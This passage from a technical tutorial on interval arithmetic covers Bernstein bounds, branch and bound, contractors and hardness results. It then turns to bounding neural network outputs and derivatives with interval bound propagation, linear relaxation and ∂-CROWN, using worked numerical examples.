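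A program can decide whether to try a higher degree without knowing the true range, because it can compute an upper limit on the excess width. For the mean value form in one variable, this limit is the width of the derivative's enclosure times the width of the box. On [0, 2] the limit is 12 × 2 = 24, while the actual excess is 9. If the limit is too large, Neumaier suggests raising the degree by one, intersecting the new result with the old one, and repeating until the improvement falls below a factor of about 2.

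### Bernstein coefficients

For polynomials, there is a way to read bounds directly from a list of numbers. Any polynomial of degree n on [l, u] can be written as

Σᵢ cᵢ·Bᵢ(x), with Bᵢ(x) = (n choose i)·(x − l)ⁱ·(u − x)ⁿ⁻ⁱ/(u − l)ⁿ,

where i runs from 0 to n. The numbers cᵢ are its *Bernstein coefficients*. The functions Bᵢ are never negative on the interval and always add up to 1, so the polynomial is a weighted average of its coefficients. It therefore stays between the smallest and the largest of them. The first and last coefficients are the values at the two ends.

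On [0, 2], the running example x³ − 3x² + 4x has the Bernstein coefficients 0, 8/3, 4/3 and 4. The smallest and largest, 0 and 4, give the exact output range and certify both output limits at once.

Each coefficient of the derivative is the difference between two neighbouring coefficients of the original polynomial, multiplied by n/(u − l), which is 1.5 here. The results are 4, −2 and 4, so the enclosure is [−2, 4], which doesn't settle whether the function is monotonic. Writing the same derivative as a polynomial of degree 3 gives the coefficients 4, 0, 0 and 4. None is negative, so the function never decreases. Cutting the interval at x = 1 also proves this, because the coefficients are then 4, 1, 1 on the left half and 1, 1, 4 on the right.

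This method suits polynomials in a few variables. The usual version for several inputs needs a coefficient for every combination of powers, so eight inputs with powers up to 3 need 4⁸ = 65,536 coefficients. A formula containing a logarithm or a sine first needs a polynomial approximation with a guaranteed error bound.

*BERN-NN* (Fatnassi and Yamamoto, 2022) used Bernstein polynomials to bound each neuron in a network and obtained tighter output bounds than methods based on linear and convex approximations. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) works with networks whose activation functions are polynomials, stored as Bernstein coefficients. When a neuron's input is confined to a smaller interval, a short calculation gives the coefficients for that interval, and the smallest and largest coefficients bound the neuron's output. The program also encloses each activation between two parallel lines,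 a form of linear relaxation. Halving the neuron's input interval reduces the gap between the lines to about a quarter.

Albool and Shoukry used these bounds to find inputs guaranteed to produce a chosen output. They tested image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, and no run took longer than 176 seconds. Depending on the network, the guaranteed region covered between 2% and 85% of the inputs that actually produce the output, averaged over three images. A method based on linear relaxation, given about the same time, guaranteed none of these inputs in any of 108 runs. These results apply to networks designed with polynomial activations, so a network that already uses max(0, z) would have to be replaced or approximated first.

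### When the box is wide

None of these methods is always the tightest. The order of a method describes what happens on small boxes, and on a large box the ranking can reverse. For 3x² − 6x + 4, widening the box from [0, 2] to [0, 10] gives:

| Method | On [0, 2] | On [0, 10] |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [1, 4] | [1, 244] |
| Natural extension | [−8, 16] | [−56, 304] |
| Nested form | [−8, 4] | [−56, 244] |
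| Mean value form about the midpoint | [−5, 7] | [−221, 319] |
| Affine arithmetic, generic product | [−2, 4] | [−146, 244] |
| Affine arithmetic, squaring rule | [1, 4] | [−71, 244] |
| Bernstein coefficients, degree 2 | [−2, 4] | [−26, 244] |
| Completed square | [1, 4] | [1, 244] |

On the wider box, the mean value form is looser than the natural extension at both ends, and both affine versions are looser at the lower end. All three build on a straight-line approximation at the centre, which fits a parabola poorly over such a long interval.

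A sharp peak causes the same trouble on a box that looks narrow. Neumaier's example is 1/(1 + x + 100x²) on [−0.1, 0.1], where the true range is about [0.48, 1.003]. The natural extension gives [0.48, 1.11]. A centred form with slopes about x = 0 gives [−0.22, 2.22], and Taylor forms get worse as the degree rises, because the Taylor series does not converge at the ends of the interval. It therefore makes sense to compute the natural extension too and intersect it with the bound from the centred or Taylor form.

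### Finding the cause from the numbers

The true range is usually unknown, but it is at least as wide as the spread of sampled values. Subtracting that spread from the enclosure's width gives an upper limit on how much wider the enclosure is than the true range. The tester can then vary one thing at a time and see how the bounds change.

Repeating the calculation with more digits is an easy way to check whether rounding is making the bounds too wide. *Ten Digits on a Train* (2026) describes an AI system doing this for a computer-assisted proof. Raising the precision from 360 to 900 bits cut the rounding error from about 10⁻¹⁰⁵ to 10⁻²⁶⁷, but the radius of the enclosure stayed at 21.16, so the width came from dependency or wrapping.

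| Observation | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled values almost fill the enclosure | There is little excess | Search for a counterexample near the limit |
| A limit is infinite | The interval of a denominator or logarithm reaches zero | Tighten that part of the formula first |
| Extra digits narrow the enclosure noticeably | Rounding | Higher precision |
| Halving the box roughly halves the excess | Repeated variables with opposing effects | Rewriting, a centred form or affine arithmetic |
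| Halving the box roughly quarters the excess | Curvature across a box that is still too wide | Cutting the box |
| The width jumps at one subtraction | Cancellation between large terms | Collecting terms, or a Taylor model on a small box |
| The width grows by a similar factor at every repeated step, but the sampled spread does not | Repeated composition or wrapping | Affine forms carried from step to step |

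## Splitting the box until the check is decided

Completing the square settled the running example, but most formulas can't be rewritten so neatly. Splitting doesn't require rewriting the formula. Enclosures tighten on smaller boxes, so a program can cut an undecided box into pieces and check each one separately. This is usually called *branch and bound*. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* traces the interval version to Skelboe in 1974 and Moore in 1976, who used it to find the minimum of a function.

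### The algorithm

To check that a function g is never negative on a box, the program puts the box in a queue and repeats these steps:

1. Take a box from the queue and compute a lower bound on g over it.
2. If the bound is zero or more, certify this box and take the next one.
3. Otherwise, evaluate g at the box's midpoint. If the value is negative, stop and report that point as a violation.
4. If the value is not negative, cut the box in two and put both halves in the queue.

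If the queue empties without a violation, g is never negative on the original box. Each cut replaces an interval [l, u] with [l, t] and [t, u], which share the point t, so every point of the old box lies in at least one of the new boxes. A point therefore leaves the search only after the program has decided the check on a box containing it. *Optimal Radius Ratio of Compact Nonuniform Packings* (2026), a computer-assisted proof about packing circles, relies on the same argument.

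If g is continuous, the program can run forever only when the true minimum of g is exactly zero. If the minimum is above zero, the excess width eventually falls below it on every piece, and all the pieces pass. If the minimum is below zero, continuity makes g negative throughout a region around its lowest point, so the program eventually tests a midpoint there and finds a violation.

### Counting the pieces in the running example

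The function to check is f′ = 3x² − 6x + 4 on [0, 2]. On a piece [a, a + h], the natural extension has the lower bound

3a² − 6(a + h) + 4 = 3(a − 1)² + 1 − 6h.

This is the value of f′ at the left end of the piece, minus 6h. Every piece passes once h is 1/6 or less, and pieces far from x = 1 pass at larger h.

| Width of piece | Pieces checked | Certified | Cut in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
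| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.125 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Bisection therefore ends with 10 certified pieces after 19 interval evaluations. The smallest of the ten lower bounds is 0.25, so the slope is at least 0.25 everywhere, which is more than the constraint requires. The endpoint rule then certifies both output limits, as before.

The mean value form needs only 4 pieces and 7 evaluations. Each evaluation takes more work, though, because the program also has to enclose the derivative.

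Using the sign of f″ = 6x − 6 works better still. Since f″ is never positive on [0, 1] and never negative on [1, 2], f′ is lowest at x = 1 on both pieces. Its value there is 1, so the check finishes with 2 pieces and 3 evaluations. This is partly luck, because the first cut falls exactly at the turning point. On [0, 1.9] the first cut misses x = 1, and f″ changes sign inside the piece that contains it. Using the mean value form for such pieces gives 3 pieces and 5 evaluations.

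### Which variable to cut

With several inputs, the program must also choose which side of the box to cut. *Hybridization of interval methods* describes three common rules: cut the widest side, cut the sides in turn, or cut the side whose variable has the largest estimated effect on the output. The last, called the *smear* rule, estimates this effect by multiplying the largest possible slope in each variable by the width of its interval.

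Cutting the widest side can waste a lot of work when the inputs have different units. Take 3x² − 6x + 4 + 0.001y, with x in [0, 2] and y in [0, 100]. The widest-side rule cuts y six times before it cuts x, which produces 64 boxes, none of them certified. The smear rule compares 6 × 2 = 12 for x with 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 for y and cuts x. It keeps cutting x and finishes with the same 10 pieces as before. Scaling all the inputs to [0, 1] first would also help the widest-side rule, but it ignores how strongly each input affects the output.

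Here, y never needs cutting. If a variable occurs only once in a formula made of continuous operations, the dependency problem doesn't affect it, and cutting it alone leaves at least one piece with the same lower bound as before. A program that uses the natural extension can therefore cut only the variables that occur more than once, which may be just a few of many inputs.

*Entropy bounds and global couplings for union-closed families* uses a rule close to smear. It cuts the box along the coordinate that contributes more to the error in its mean value bound, or across the wider side when that estimate is unavailable. The choice of cut affects only speed, since the proof holds as long as the program keeps both halves.

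### The queue, the stopping width and the budget

If the constraint holds, the order of the queue doesn't change the number of boxes the program processes, because it has to certify all of them. The order does affect how soon the program finds a violation if there is one, how much memory it needs, and which boxes remain undecided if it stops early.

Taking the box with the lowest bound first is a good default, because it searches where a violation is most likely and raises the weakest bound as early as possible. Taking the newest box first uses the least memory, since only about one box per level of splitting is waiting at any time. Taking the largest box first spreads the effort evenly over the domain.

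A practical program also needs a limit on cutting. *A Subdivision Solver for Systems of Large Dense Polynomials* (2016) cuts only sides wider than a chosen width. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which checks learned functions meant to prove that a control system is stable, sets a tolerance and a maximum depth. In *Entropy bounds and global couplings*, the two-variable checks stop with an error after 500,000 boxes or beyond 65 levels of cutting, on the principle that "Resource limits cause failure, not acceptance." *A proof of the Reinhardt conjecture* (2026) follows the same rule and either cuts further or keeps as unresolved any box that its proof needs to eliminate but can't.

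When the budget runs out, the verdict is "undecided", but the bounds proved so far still hold. Suppose the program checks f′ on the largest remaining box first and stops after 7 evaluations. It has certified [0, 0.5], and the three remaining boxes have lower bounds of −1.25, −2 and −1.25. This proves that f′ is never negative on a quarter of the interval and never below −2 on the rest. A useful report therefore includes the remaining boxes, the lowest bound among them, the certified share of the volume and the lowest value found at any tested point, so that an expert can see whether the undecided region matters in practice.

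The report should also distinguish proof from testing. In *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*, Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026) estimate the starting states from which a vehicle safely reaches its path. They use interval branch and bound to verify an inner region defined by a known quadratic function. They test the larger region around it, which comes from a neural network, only on samples, and give statistical limits on what those samples can miss.

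### When the minimum is exactly zero

The function x³ − 3x² + 3x never decreases, because its derivative is 3(x − 1)². If the derivative is written as 3x² − 6x + 3, its natural interval extension gives the lower bound 3(a − 1)² − 6h on a piece [a, a + h]. For the piece that starts at x = 1, this bound is −6h, which is negative however narrow the piece is. Splitting therefore never proves the constraint with this form, and checking midpoints never finds a violation, because none exists. The number of undecided pieces also grows as the pieces get narrower, and at a width of 1/512 there are 63 of them around x = 1.

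The mean value form has the same problem. On the two pieces of width h that meet at x = 1, its lower bound is −2.25h², which is much closer to zero but still negative.

Relaxing the constraint slightly lets the program finish. To certify f′ ≥ −0.01 with the natural extension, the pieces near x = 1 must be no wider than 1/600, which bisection reaches at 1/1024. The numbers of certified pieces are:

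| Requirement on [0, 2] | Natural extension | Mean value form |
|---|---|---|
| f′ ≥ −0.01 | 155 | 10 |
| f′ ≥ −0.0001 | 1,487 | 18 |
| f′ ≥ 0 | never finishes | never finishes |

Making the tolerance 100 times smaller multiplies the first count by almost ten but adds only eight pieces to the second. This agrees with the general theory in *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020), where the work for a tolerance ε grows like a power of 1/ε with bounds of order 1, but only like log(1/ε) with bounds of order 2. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) calls the pile-up of small boxes around a minimum the *cluster effect*, credits Du and Kearfott with first studying it, and reports that overcoming it requires bounds of at least order 2.

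The running example's output also touches its limit, since it must not go below 0 and f(0) is exactly 0. On a piece [0, h], the natural extension of x³ − 3x² + 4x has the lower bound −3h², which is negative however small h is, so splitting the box for the output check alone would never certify this limit. The monotonicity certificate proves it immediately, because it shows that f is increasing, so its minimum is f(0).

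When a constraint might hold with equality, it therefore makes sense to look for a sign or an algebraic form before splitting further. For 3(x − 1)², the sign of f″ works if a cut falls exactly at x = 1, and the squared form needs no cut. Otherwise, the user can accept a stated tolerance or leave out a small region around the touching point. The algorithm in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions* takes an excluded region as an input, but the certificate doesn't cover that region.

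### Growth with the number of inputs

In the running example, the narrowest pieces were one sixteenth of the interval. Cutting each of eight inputs into 16 parts gives 16⁸ boxes, or about 4.3 billion. Checking them at a million boxes per second takes 72 minutes. With the 13 inputs of the COMPAS model, the same cut gives 4.5 × 10¹⁵ boxes, which would take over 140 years to check at that rate.

Adaptive splitting works better than a uniform cut because it leaves easy regions in large boxes. But *Power and beauty of interval methods* notes that halving a box once in every direction produces up to 2ⁿ parts for n inputs. *Hybridization of interval methods* puts the practical limit of these methods at a few dozen variables, even for well-developed solvers.

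The structure of the formula can matter more than the number of inputs. If g is a sum of eight terms, each containing a different input, the program can split each input's interval separately and add the terms' lowest bounds, because the terms share no variables. With sixteen parts per input, this takes 8 × 16 = 128 pieces instead of 4.3 billion boxes. Learned formulas are often partly separable in this way, so it is worth looking for this structure before running a long check.

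### What the hardness results imply

Gaganov first proved that computing the exact range of a polynomial over a box is NP-hard, and the problem remains NP-hard for quadratic polynomials, as Kreinovich and Kosheleva explain in *Approximate Version of Interval Computation Is Still NP-Hard*. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Their proof uses the variance of n inputs, where input i ranges over [−sᵢ, sᵢ] and each sᵢ is a whole number. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. It can reach the average of the sᵢ² only if every input is at an end of its interval and the inputs add up to zero, which requires splitting the sᵢ into two groups with equal sums. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 can be split this way, since 1 + 2 = 3, but 1, 1 and 3 can't. Computing the exact upper limit of the variance would therefore decide whether such a split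 exists, a problem already known to be NP-hard. Kreinovich and Kosheleva extend the result to approximations, showing that for any fixed factor k, guaranteeing an enclosure at most k times as wide as the true range is also NP-hard.

The same holds for shape constraints. *Optimization over Nonnegative and Convex Polynomials With and Without Semidefinite Programming* (2018) proves that testing whether a cubic polynomial is monotonic over a box is NP-hard. Ahmadi and Hall (2018) prove the same for convexity in *On the Complexity of Detecting Convexity over a Box*. Curmei and Hall (2020), in *Shape-Constrained Regression using Sum of Squares Polynomials*, show that fitting the best polynomial with bounded derivatives is also NP-hard from degree 3 upwards.

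A quadratic polynomial is easy to test for monotonicity because its partial derivatives are linear. After collecting terms, each variable occurs only once in each derivative, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range. The derivatives of a cubic are quadratic, so a variable can occur more than once, and interval arithmetic can then overestimate the range.

These results rule out a fast check that always decides whether the constraint holds, however it computes its bounds. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so we can infer very little from it about any particular model. *On the Exponentiation of Interval Matrices* (2009) notes that computing the range to a given accuracy is no longer NP-hard once the number of variables is fixed. The friction model has three inputs, so the theorems give no reason to expect a long check. For a formula with 30 inputs, the only way to find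 out whether the check takes long is to run it.

Small boxes are also usually easy to check. Lakeyev and Kreinovich (1995), in *If Input Intervals Are Small Enough*, analyse a simple method that bounds each partial derivative and, if none of the bounds contains zero, applies the endpoint rule. They prove that, for a rational function, this gives the exact range on almost all sufficiently small boxes. The exceptions lie near points where a derivative is zero. This explains why splitting often settles most of a domain quickly and is slow only on a few thin regions. The general problem is still hard, because covering a wide domain can take an enormous number of sufficiently small boxes.

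### Shrinking a box before cutting it

A *contractor* takes a box and a condition, and removes parts of the box where the condition cannot hold. It never removes a point where the condition holds. To check a constraint, the program gives the contractor the constraint's *violation* as the condition. If the contractor removes the whole box, the box contains no violation, and the program can certify it without splitting it.

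For the running example, a violation would need 3x² − 6x + 4 < 0, or 3x² + 4 < 6x. If x lies in [l, u], this inequality limits x from both sides:

- Since 3x² is at least 3l², x must be greater than (3l² + 4)/6.
- Since 6x is at most 6u, x must be less than √((6u − 4)/3).

The first round shrinks [0, 2] to [0.667, 1.633]. Using the new limits, the second round leaves [0.889, 1.390] and the third leaves [1.062, 1.203]. In the fourth round, x would have to be above 1.230 and below 1.036, which is impossible, so the contractor has certified the constraint on all of [0, 2] without cutting it. The natural extension needed 10 pieces.

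A program can derive these steps from the expression tree. It works up the tree to compute an interval for each operation, then back down, using the condition at the top to narrow the intervals below. *Hybridization of interval methods* illustrates this with the equation 2x = z − y², where x is in [0, 20], y in [−10, 10] and z in [0, 16]. Neither 2x nor y² can be negative, and they sum to z, so neither can exceed 16. One pass up and down narrows x to [0, 8] and y to [−4, 4], cutting the box's volume by 84%.

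This kind of contractor works best when each variable occurs only once. With repeated variables it may remove little or nothing, but it remains safe. *Contractor Filters* (2026) distinguishes a weak contractor like this, which leaves in points it could have removed, from an unsound one, which removes points that satisfy the condition. When a contractor stops making progress, the program cuts the box in half and contracts each half, which is called *branch and contract*.

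Contractors don't solve the touching-zero case. For 3x² − 6x + 3, the two limits move slowly towards x = 1 but never cross. After 100 rounds, the lower limit is still about 0.02 below 1. Programs therefore usually stop contracting once a round shrinks the box by less than a set proportion. The small box that remains still shows the user where the constraint comes closest to failing.

The removed parts are safe only for the constraint that the contractor used. A program that shrinks the box while checking monotonicity must go back to the full box before it checks the output limits.

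## Checking neural networks

Splitting and contracting work on a neural network as they do on any other formula, but a network repeats each input far more often. With 100 neurons in the first hidden layer, an input can occur 100 times, and each later layer combines those occurrences again. Completing the square can't remove the repetition in such a formula, so checking a network requires other ways to limit the dependency problem.

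### Interval bound propagation

*Interval bound propagation* is the natural interval extension of a network, calculated layer by layer. A layer that receives the values x computes the weighted sums z = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. It then applies a non-linear activation function, σ, to each sum.

It is convenient to describe the box by its centre μ and its radius r, so that input j lies in [μⱼ − rⱼ, μⱼ + rⱼ]. The weighted sums then lie in

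Wμ + b ± |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Moving input j by up to rⱼ changes sum i by up to |Wᵢⱼ|·rⱼ, and in a box all the inputs can push the sum in the same direction at once.

The program then applies the activation function σ to both ends of each interval. This is enough to bound the output when σ never decreases, as is true of two common choices, ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as max(0, z), and the S-shaped function tanh. The midpoints and half-widths of the resulting intervals are the centre and radius for the next layer. The calculation takes roughly twice as long as evaluating the network at one point, because each layer needs one multiplication by W and one by |W|.

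Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

It equals 0 up to x = −1, rises with slope 1 until x = 0, and equals 1 from there on. On [−0.5, 1], interval bound propagation goes as follows:

1. The input has centre 0.25 and radius 0.75.
2. The sums x + 1 and x have centres 1.25 and 0.25, both with radius 0.75, so they lie in [0.5, 2] and [−0.5, 1].
3. ReLU leaves [0.5, 2] unchanged and turns [−0.5, 1] into [0, 1].
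4. These intervals have centres 1.25 and 0.5 and radii 0.75 and 0.5. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the output has centre 0.75 and radius 1.25.

The output bound is therefore [−0.5, 2], five times as wide as the true range, [0.5, 1]. Its lower limit would require x to be −0.5 in one neuron and 1 in the other.

The excess usually grows with depth, as it did over the repeated steps of the recurrent network. Suppose a neuron adds 100 values from the previous layer with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If each value's interval has radius r, interval arithmetic gives the sum a radius of 100 × 0.1 × r = 10r. But if the 100 contributions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically varies by only about √100 × 0.1 × r = r. The bounds can then grow about tenfold in each such layer while the values vary no more than before.

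### Bounds on the slope

By the chain rule, the derivatives of a network with K hidden layers are the entries of the product

W⁽ᴷ⁺¹⁾·D⁽ᴷ⁾·W⁽ᴷ⁾ ⋯ D⁽¹⁾·W⁽¹⁾.

Each W holds the weights of one layer, and each D is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes σ′(z). The weights are fixed, so only the slopes vary over the box. Interval bound propagation has already produced an interval [l, u] for every z, which limits the slopes:

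- For ReLU, the slope is 1 if l ≥ 0, 0 if u ≤ 0, and somewhere in [0, 1] otherwise.
- For tanh, the slope is 1 − tanh²z, which is 1 at z = 0 and falls on either side. If z lies in [−0.5, 1], the slope lies in about [0.42, 1].

Multiplying these intervals by the weights gives an enclosure of every partial derivative.

With one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the slope in xᵢ is a sum over the neurons. A neuron with output weight vⱼ and input weight wⱼᵢ adds vⱼwⱼᵢ when it is active (z > 0) and nothing when it is inactive. To get the lower limit of the slope, the program adds the contributions of all the neurons that are active throughout the box, plus any negative contributions from neurons that are active in only part of it.

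On [−0.5, 1], the sum x + 1 is always positive, so its neuron contributes 1 to the slope. The sum x changes sign, so its neuron contributes −1 or 0. The slope therefore lies in [0, 1], so f never decreases. The endpoint rule then gives the exact output range, [f(−0.5), f(1)] = [0.5, 1]. As with the cubic, the derivative bound settles an output limit that the output bound could not.

On [−2, 1], both sums change sign. The slope bound is [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], so monotonicity is undecided. Cutting the interval at −1 and 0, where the two neurons switch on, gives exact slopes:

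| Piece | Slope of ReLU(x + 1) | Slope of ReLU(x) | Slope of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, −1] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [−1, 0] | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [0, 1] | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No slope is negative, so f never decreases on [−2, 1], and its range is [f(−2), f(1)] = [0, 1].

On [−1, 0], both sums reach zero at one end. This doesn't widen the slope bounds, because ReLU(z) equals z throughout an interval where z is never negative, and 0 throughout one where z is never positive. A program that assigned the slope [0, 1] to every interval touching zero would get [−1, 1] on this piece and fail to certify it.

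For monotonicity alone, splitting the interval at its midpoint is enough. On [−2, −0.5] the neuron for x is always inactive, and on [−0.5, 1] the neuron for x + 1 is always active, so both pieces have the slope bound [0, 1].

With several inputs, a neuron switches on at the surface z = w·x + b = 0, which usually crosses the box at an angle, so cuts parallel to the box's sides can only approximate it. Many verifiers instead split on the neuron's state. They check z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases, adding the inequality as a constraint in each. Splitting on k undecided neurons produces up to 2ᵏ cases.

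### What interval bounds cannot prove

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that retraining a network to tighten its interval bounds has limits. They consider networks that classify a point by the sign of the output and ask whether interval bound propagation can prove that the sign stays the same throughout an interval around each point.

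Their main example has only three points. The output must be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. The points are 2 apart, so intervals of radius less than 1 around them don't overlap. **No feedforward ReLU network of any size lets interval bound propagation prove the correct sign for every radius below 1.**

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a network allows all these proofs. Its output is then negative just below −1, positive between −1 and 1, and negative just above 1. Because the output is continuous, it must be zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two different inputs, some interval strictly between them has an enclosure that contains this output. So some interval strictly inside (−1, 1) has an enclosure that contains zero, and the program can't prove that the output is positive there. This contradicts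 the assumption.

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, shows why the second step holds. It is zero at x = −1, where the ReLU terms are 0 and 1, and at x = 1, where they are 1 and 0. It would also be zero if both terms were 0.5. No input produces that combination, but interval arithmetic allows it on [−0.5, 0.5] because it bounds each term separately by [0, 0.5]. On [−ρ, ρ], the enclosure is [1 − 2ρ, 1]. Interval bound propagation can therefore prove f positive on this interval only when ρ is below 0.5, although f is positive there whenever ρ is below 1.

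Mirman and colleagues prove a stricter limit for networks with one hidden layer. They consider points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, where the output must alternate between −1 and 1 from each point to the next. If interval bound propagation must prove the correct sign within a radius α of every point, where 0 < α ≤ 1, no such network can handle ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. The brackets mean rounding up. This rules out 9 points for a radius of 0.5 and 25 points for a radius of 0.1, however many neurons the layer has.

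This limit comes from slopes that cancel in the function but add up in the enclosure. A zigzag through the points has slopes of 1 and −1. At each turn the slope changes by 2, so a neuron that contributes 2 or −2 must switch on and stay on for all later points. After ten turns, the total slope is still 1 or −1, but the absolute contributions add up to about 20. Using some neurons that are active to the left instead of the right only partly reduces this buildup. With ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, the absolute slopes at one end of the row always add up to more than 2/α, and some point's enclosure then includes zero.

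Networks can satisfy these requirements, even though interval arithmetic cannot prove that they do. For any set of labelled points on a line, Mirman and colleagues construct a network with one hidden layer that places a triangular bump over each point and has the correct sign at every radius up to half the smallest distance between points.

The theorems leave several routes open:

- **Splitting.** They concern one interval calculation on each box. For 1 − |x|, cutting [−ρ, ρ] at zero gives [1 − ρ, 1] on both halves, which proves the correct sign for every ρ below 1.
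- **A fixed margin.** The three-point theorem requires a proof for every radius up to 1. Earlier research that Mirman and colleagues cite shows that networks with interval bounds close to the true range can approximate any continuous function, and that two hidden layers are enough. A radius of 0.99 is therefore possible with a suitable network.
- **Derivative bounds.** The theorems are about enclosures of the output. They place no limit on proving monotonicity from slopes, and a function that keeps rising never returns to an earlier value.
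- **Other methods.** The theorems apply to plain intervals, not to methods that keep track of dependencies.

Mirman and colleagues present their theorems as an explanation for slow progress in image classification. In 2021, the best classifiers had a provable accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while ordinary accuracy exceeded 95%. The theorems can explain only part of this gap, because the three-point theorem requires regions that almost touch and the stricter limit applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

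They also note that their proofs do not cover activations that both rise and fall, such as the absolute value. If |x| is treated as a single operation, interval arithmetic encloses 1 − |x| exactly. In their preliminary experiments, however, replacing ReLU with such activations did not make networks easier to train or verify.

### Linear relaxation

*Linear relaxation* keeps some of the dependence on the inputs by enclosing each activation between two straight lines. If z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, then

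λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any λ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the function's values at the two ends of the interval. If z never changes sign, ReLU is already linear and needs no approximation.

To find a lower bound on the output, the program starts at the last layer and works backwards. It replaces each activation by its lower line where the coefficient is positive and by its upper line where the coefficient is negative. It then collects terms, so that contributions from the same source can cancel, and moves to the previous layer. The result is a linear function in which each input occurs once, so its exact minimum over the box is easy to find.

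For f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) on [−0.5, 1], the neuron for x + 1 is always active, so ReLU(x + 1) is just x + 1. The upper line for ReLU(x) is (2x + 1)/3, and λ = 1 gives the lower line x. Substituting these lines gives

- f(x) ≥ x + 1 − (2x + 1)/3 = (x + 2)/3, which is at least 0.5
- f(x) ≤ x + 1 − x = 1.

This is the exact range. The choice of λ can greatly affect the bound. With λ = 0, the bound would be f(x) ≤ x + 1, which only proves an upper limit of 2.

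On [−2, 1], both neurons are undecided. A common rule sets λ to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which gives [−1, 2] here, no better than plain intervals. The best choices, λ = 1/3 for ReLU(x + 1) in the lower bound and λ = 2/3 for ReLU(x) in the upper bound, give about [−0.33, 1.33].

| Method | On [−0.5, 1] | On [−2, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Interval bound propagation | [−0.5, 2] | [−1, 2] |
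| Linear relaxation, common rule for λ | [0.5, 1] | [−1, 2] |
| Linear relaxation, best λ | [0.5, 1] | [−0.33, 1.33] |

CROWN is a widely used method of this kind, and a version called α-CROWN searches for the best lines. DeepPoly is similar. All three take more time and memory than interval bound propagation, because they store coefficients that relate neurons to one another as well as two limits per neuron.

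### Extending linear relaxation to derivatives

Researchers have applied these methods to derivatives mainly to check networks that solve differential equations. A *physics-informed neural network* takes a position and a time as inputs, and training adjusts it until its output nearly satisfies a given equation. The *residual* is the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the equation, and it combines the output with its first and second derivatives. A program that can bound a residual can therefore also bound the derivatives in monotonicity and convexity constraints.

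Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, extend CROWN to these derivatives. Their method, ∂-CROWN, has four steps:

1. Run CROWN to find linear functions of the inputs that bound every weighted sum z in the network.
2. Enclose the activation's slope σ′(z) between two lines in z, and replace z by its bounds from step 1. The chain rule then gives linear bounds on the first derivatives.
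3. Do the same with σ″(z) to bound the second derivatives.
4. Combine the results into bounds on the residual.

The residual can contain products of two varying quantities, such as the output times its slope. For these, the program uses *McCormick envelopes*. If p is at least p₁ and q is at least q₁, then (p − p₁)(q − q₁) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

pq ≥ p₁q + q₁p − p₁q₁.

The right-hand side is linear in p and q. Using the other limits in the same way gives a second lower bound and two upper bounds.

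Working backwards through the whole network for every derivative takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of layers. Eiras and colleagues avoid this by inserting the bounds from step 1 as soon as they need them, so the number of steps is proportional to the number of layers. This can loosen the bounds slightly, but it leaves more time for splitting the domain.

They compared ∂-CROWN with two alternatives on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. The network had eight hidden layers of 20 neurons. Each method had about three hours to bound the largest squared residual over the whole domain, using the same splitting procedure:

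| Method | Splits | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 5,000,000 | 2,780 |
| Linear relaxation, full backward pass | 19,000 | 178 |
| ∂-CROWN | 130,000 | 13 |

Plain intervals processed many more pieces in the time allowed, but gave a worse overall bound because their bounds on each piece were looser. The best bound was still far above 0.018, the largest value in a million samples. ∂-CROWN reduced its bound to 0.103 after two million splits and over three days on a laptop.

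Such a long calculation can be worthwhile because random samples can miss large errors. In another test, they checked a published network for the diffusion-sorption equation, which describes how contaminants spread through groundwater. The largest squared residual at 10,000 random points was 0.0011, which suggests a good solution, but at a million points it was 21.09. ∂-CROWN proved that the squared residual is at most 21.34 over the whole domain, so the larger sample had come close to the true maximum. The proof took about four weeks of computing.

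### Newer derivative bounds

Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, use intervals in centre-radius form for derivatives of any order. Their method calculates a derivative exactly at the centre of a box and bounds how far it can move from there, much like a centred form. For first derivatives in a tanh network, each layer works as follows:

1. Start with the slope p of each weighted sum z at the centre and a limit P on how far that slope can change. In the first layer, P is zero because z is linear in the inputs.
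2. The slope's size is at most |p| + P throughout the box. Multiplying by the radius of each input and adding the results limits how far z can move.
3. From that limit, calculate how far the activation's slope can move from its central value s. Call this Q.
4. The product of the two slopes can then move from its central value by at most (|s| + Q)(|p| + P) − |s·p|.
5. Multiply by the absolute values of the next layer's weights to get the new P.

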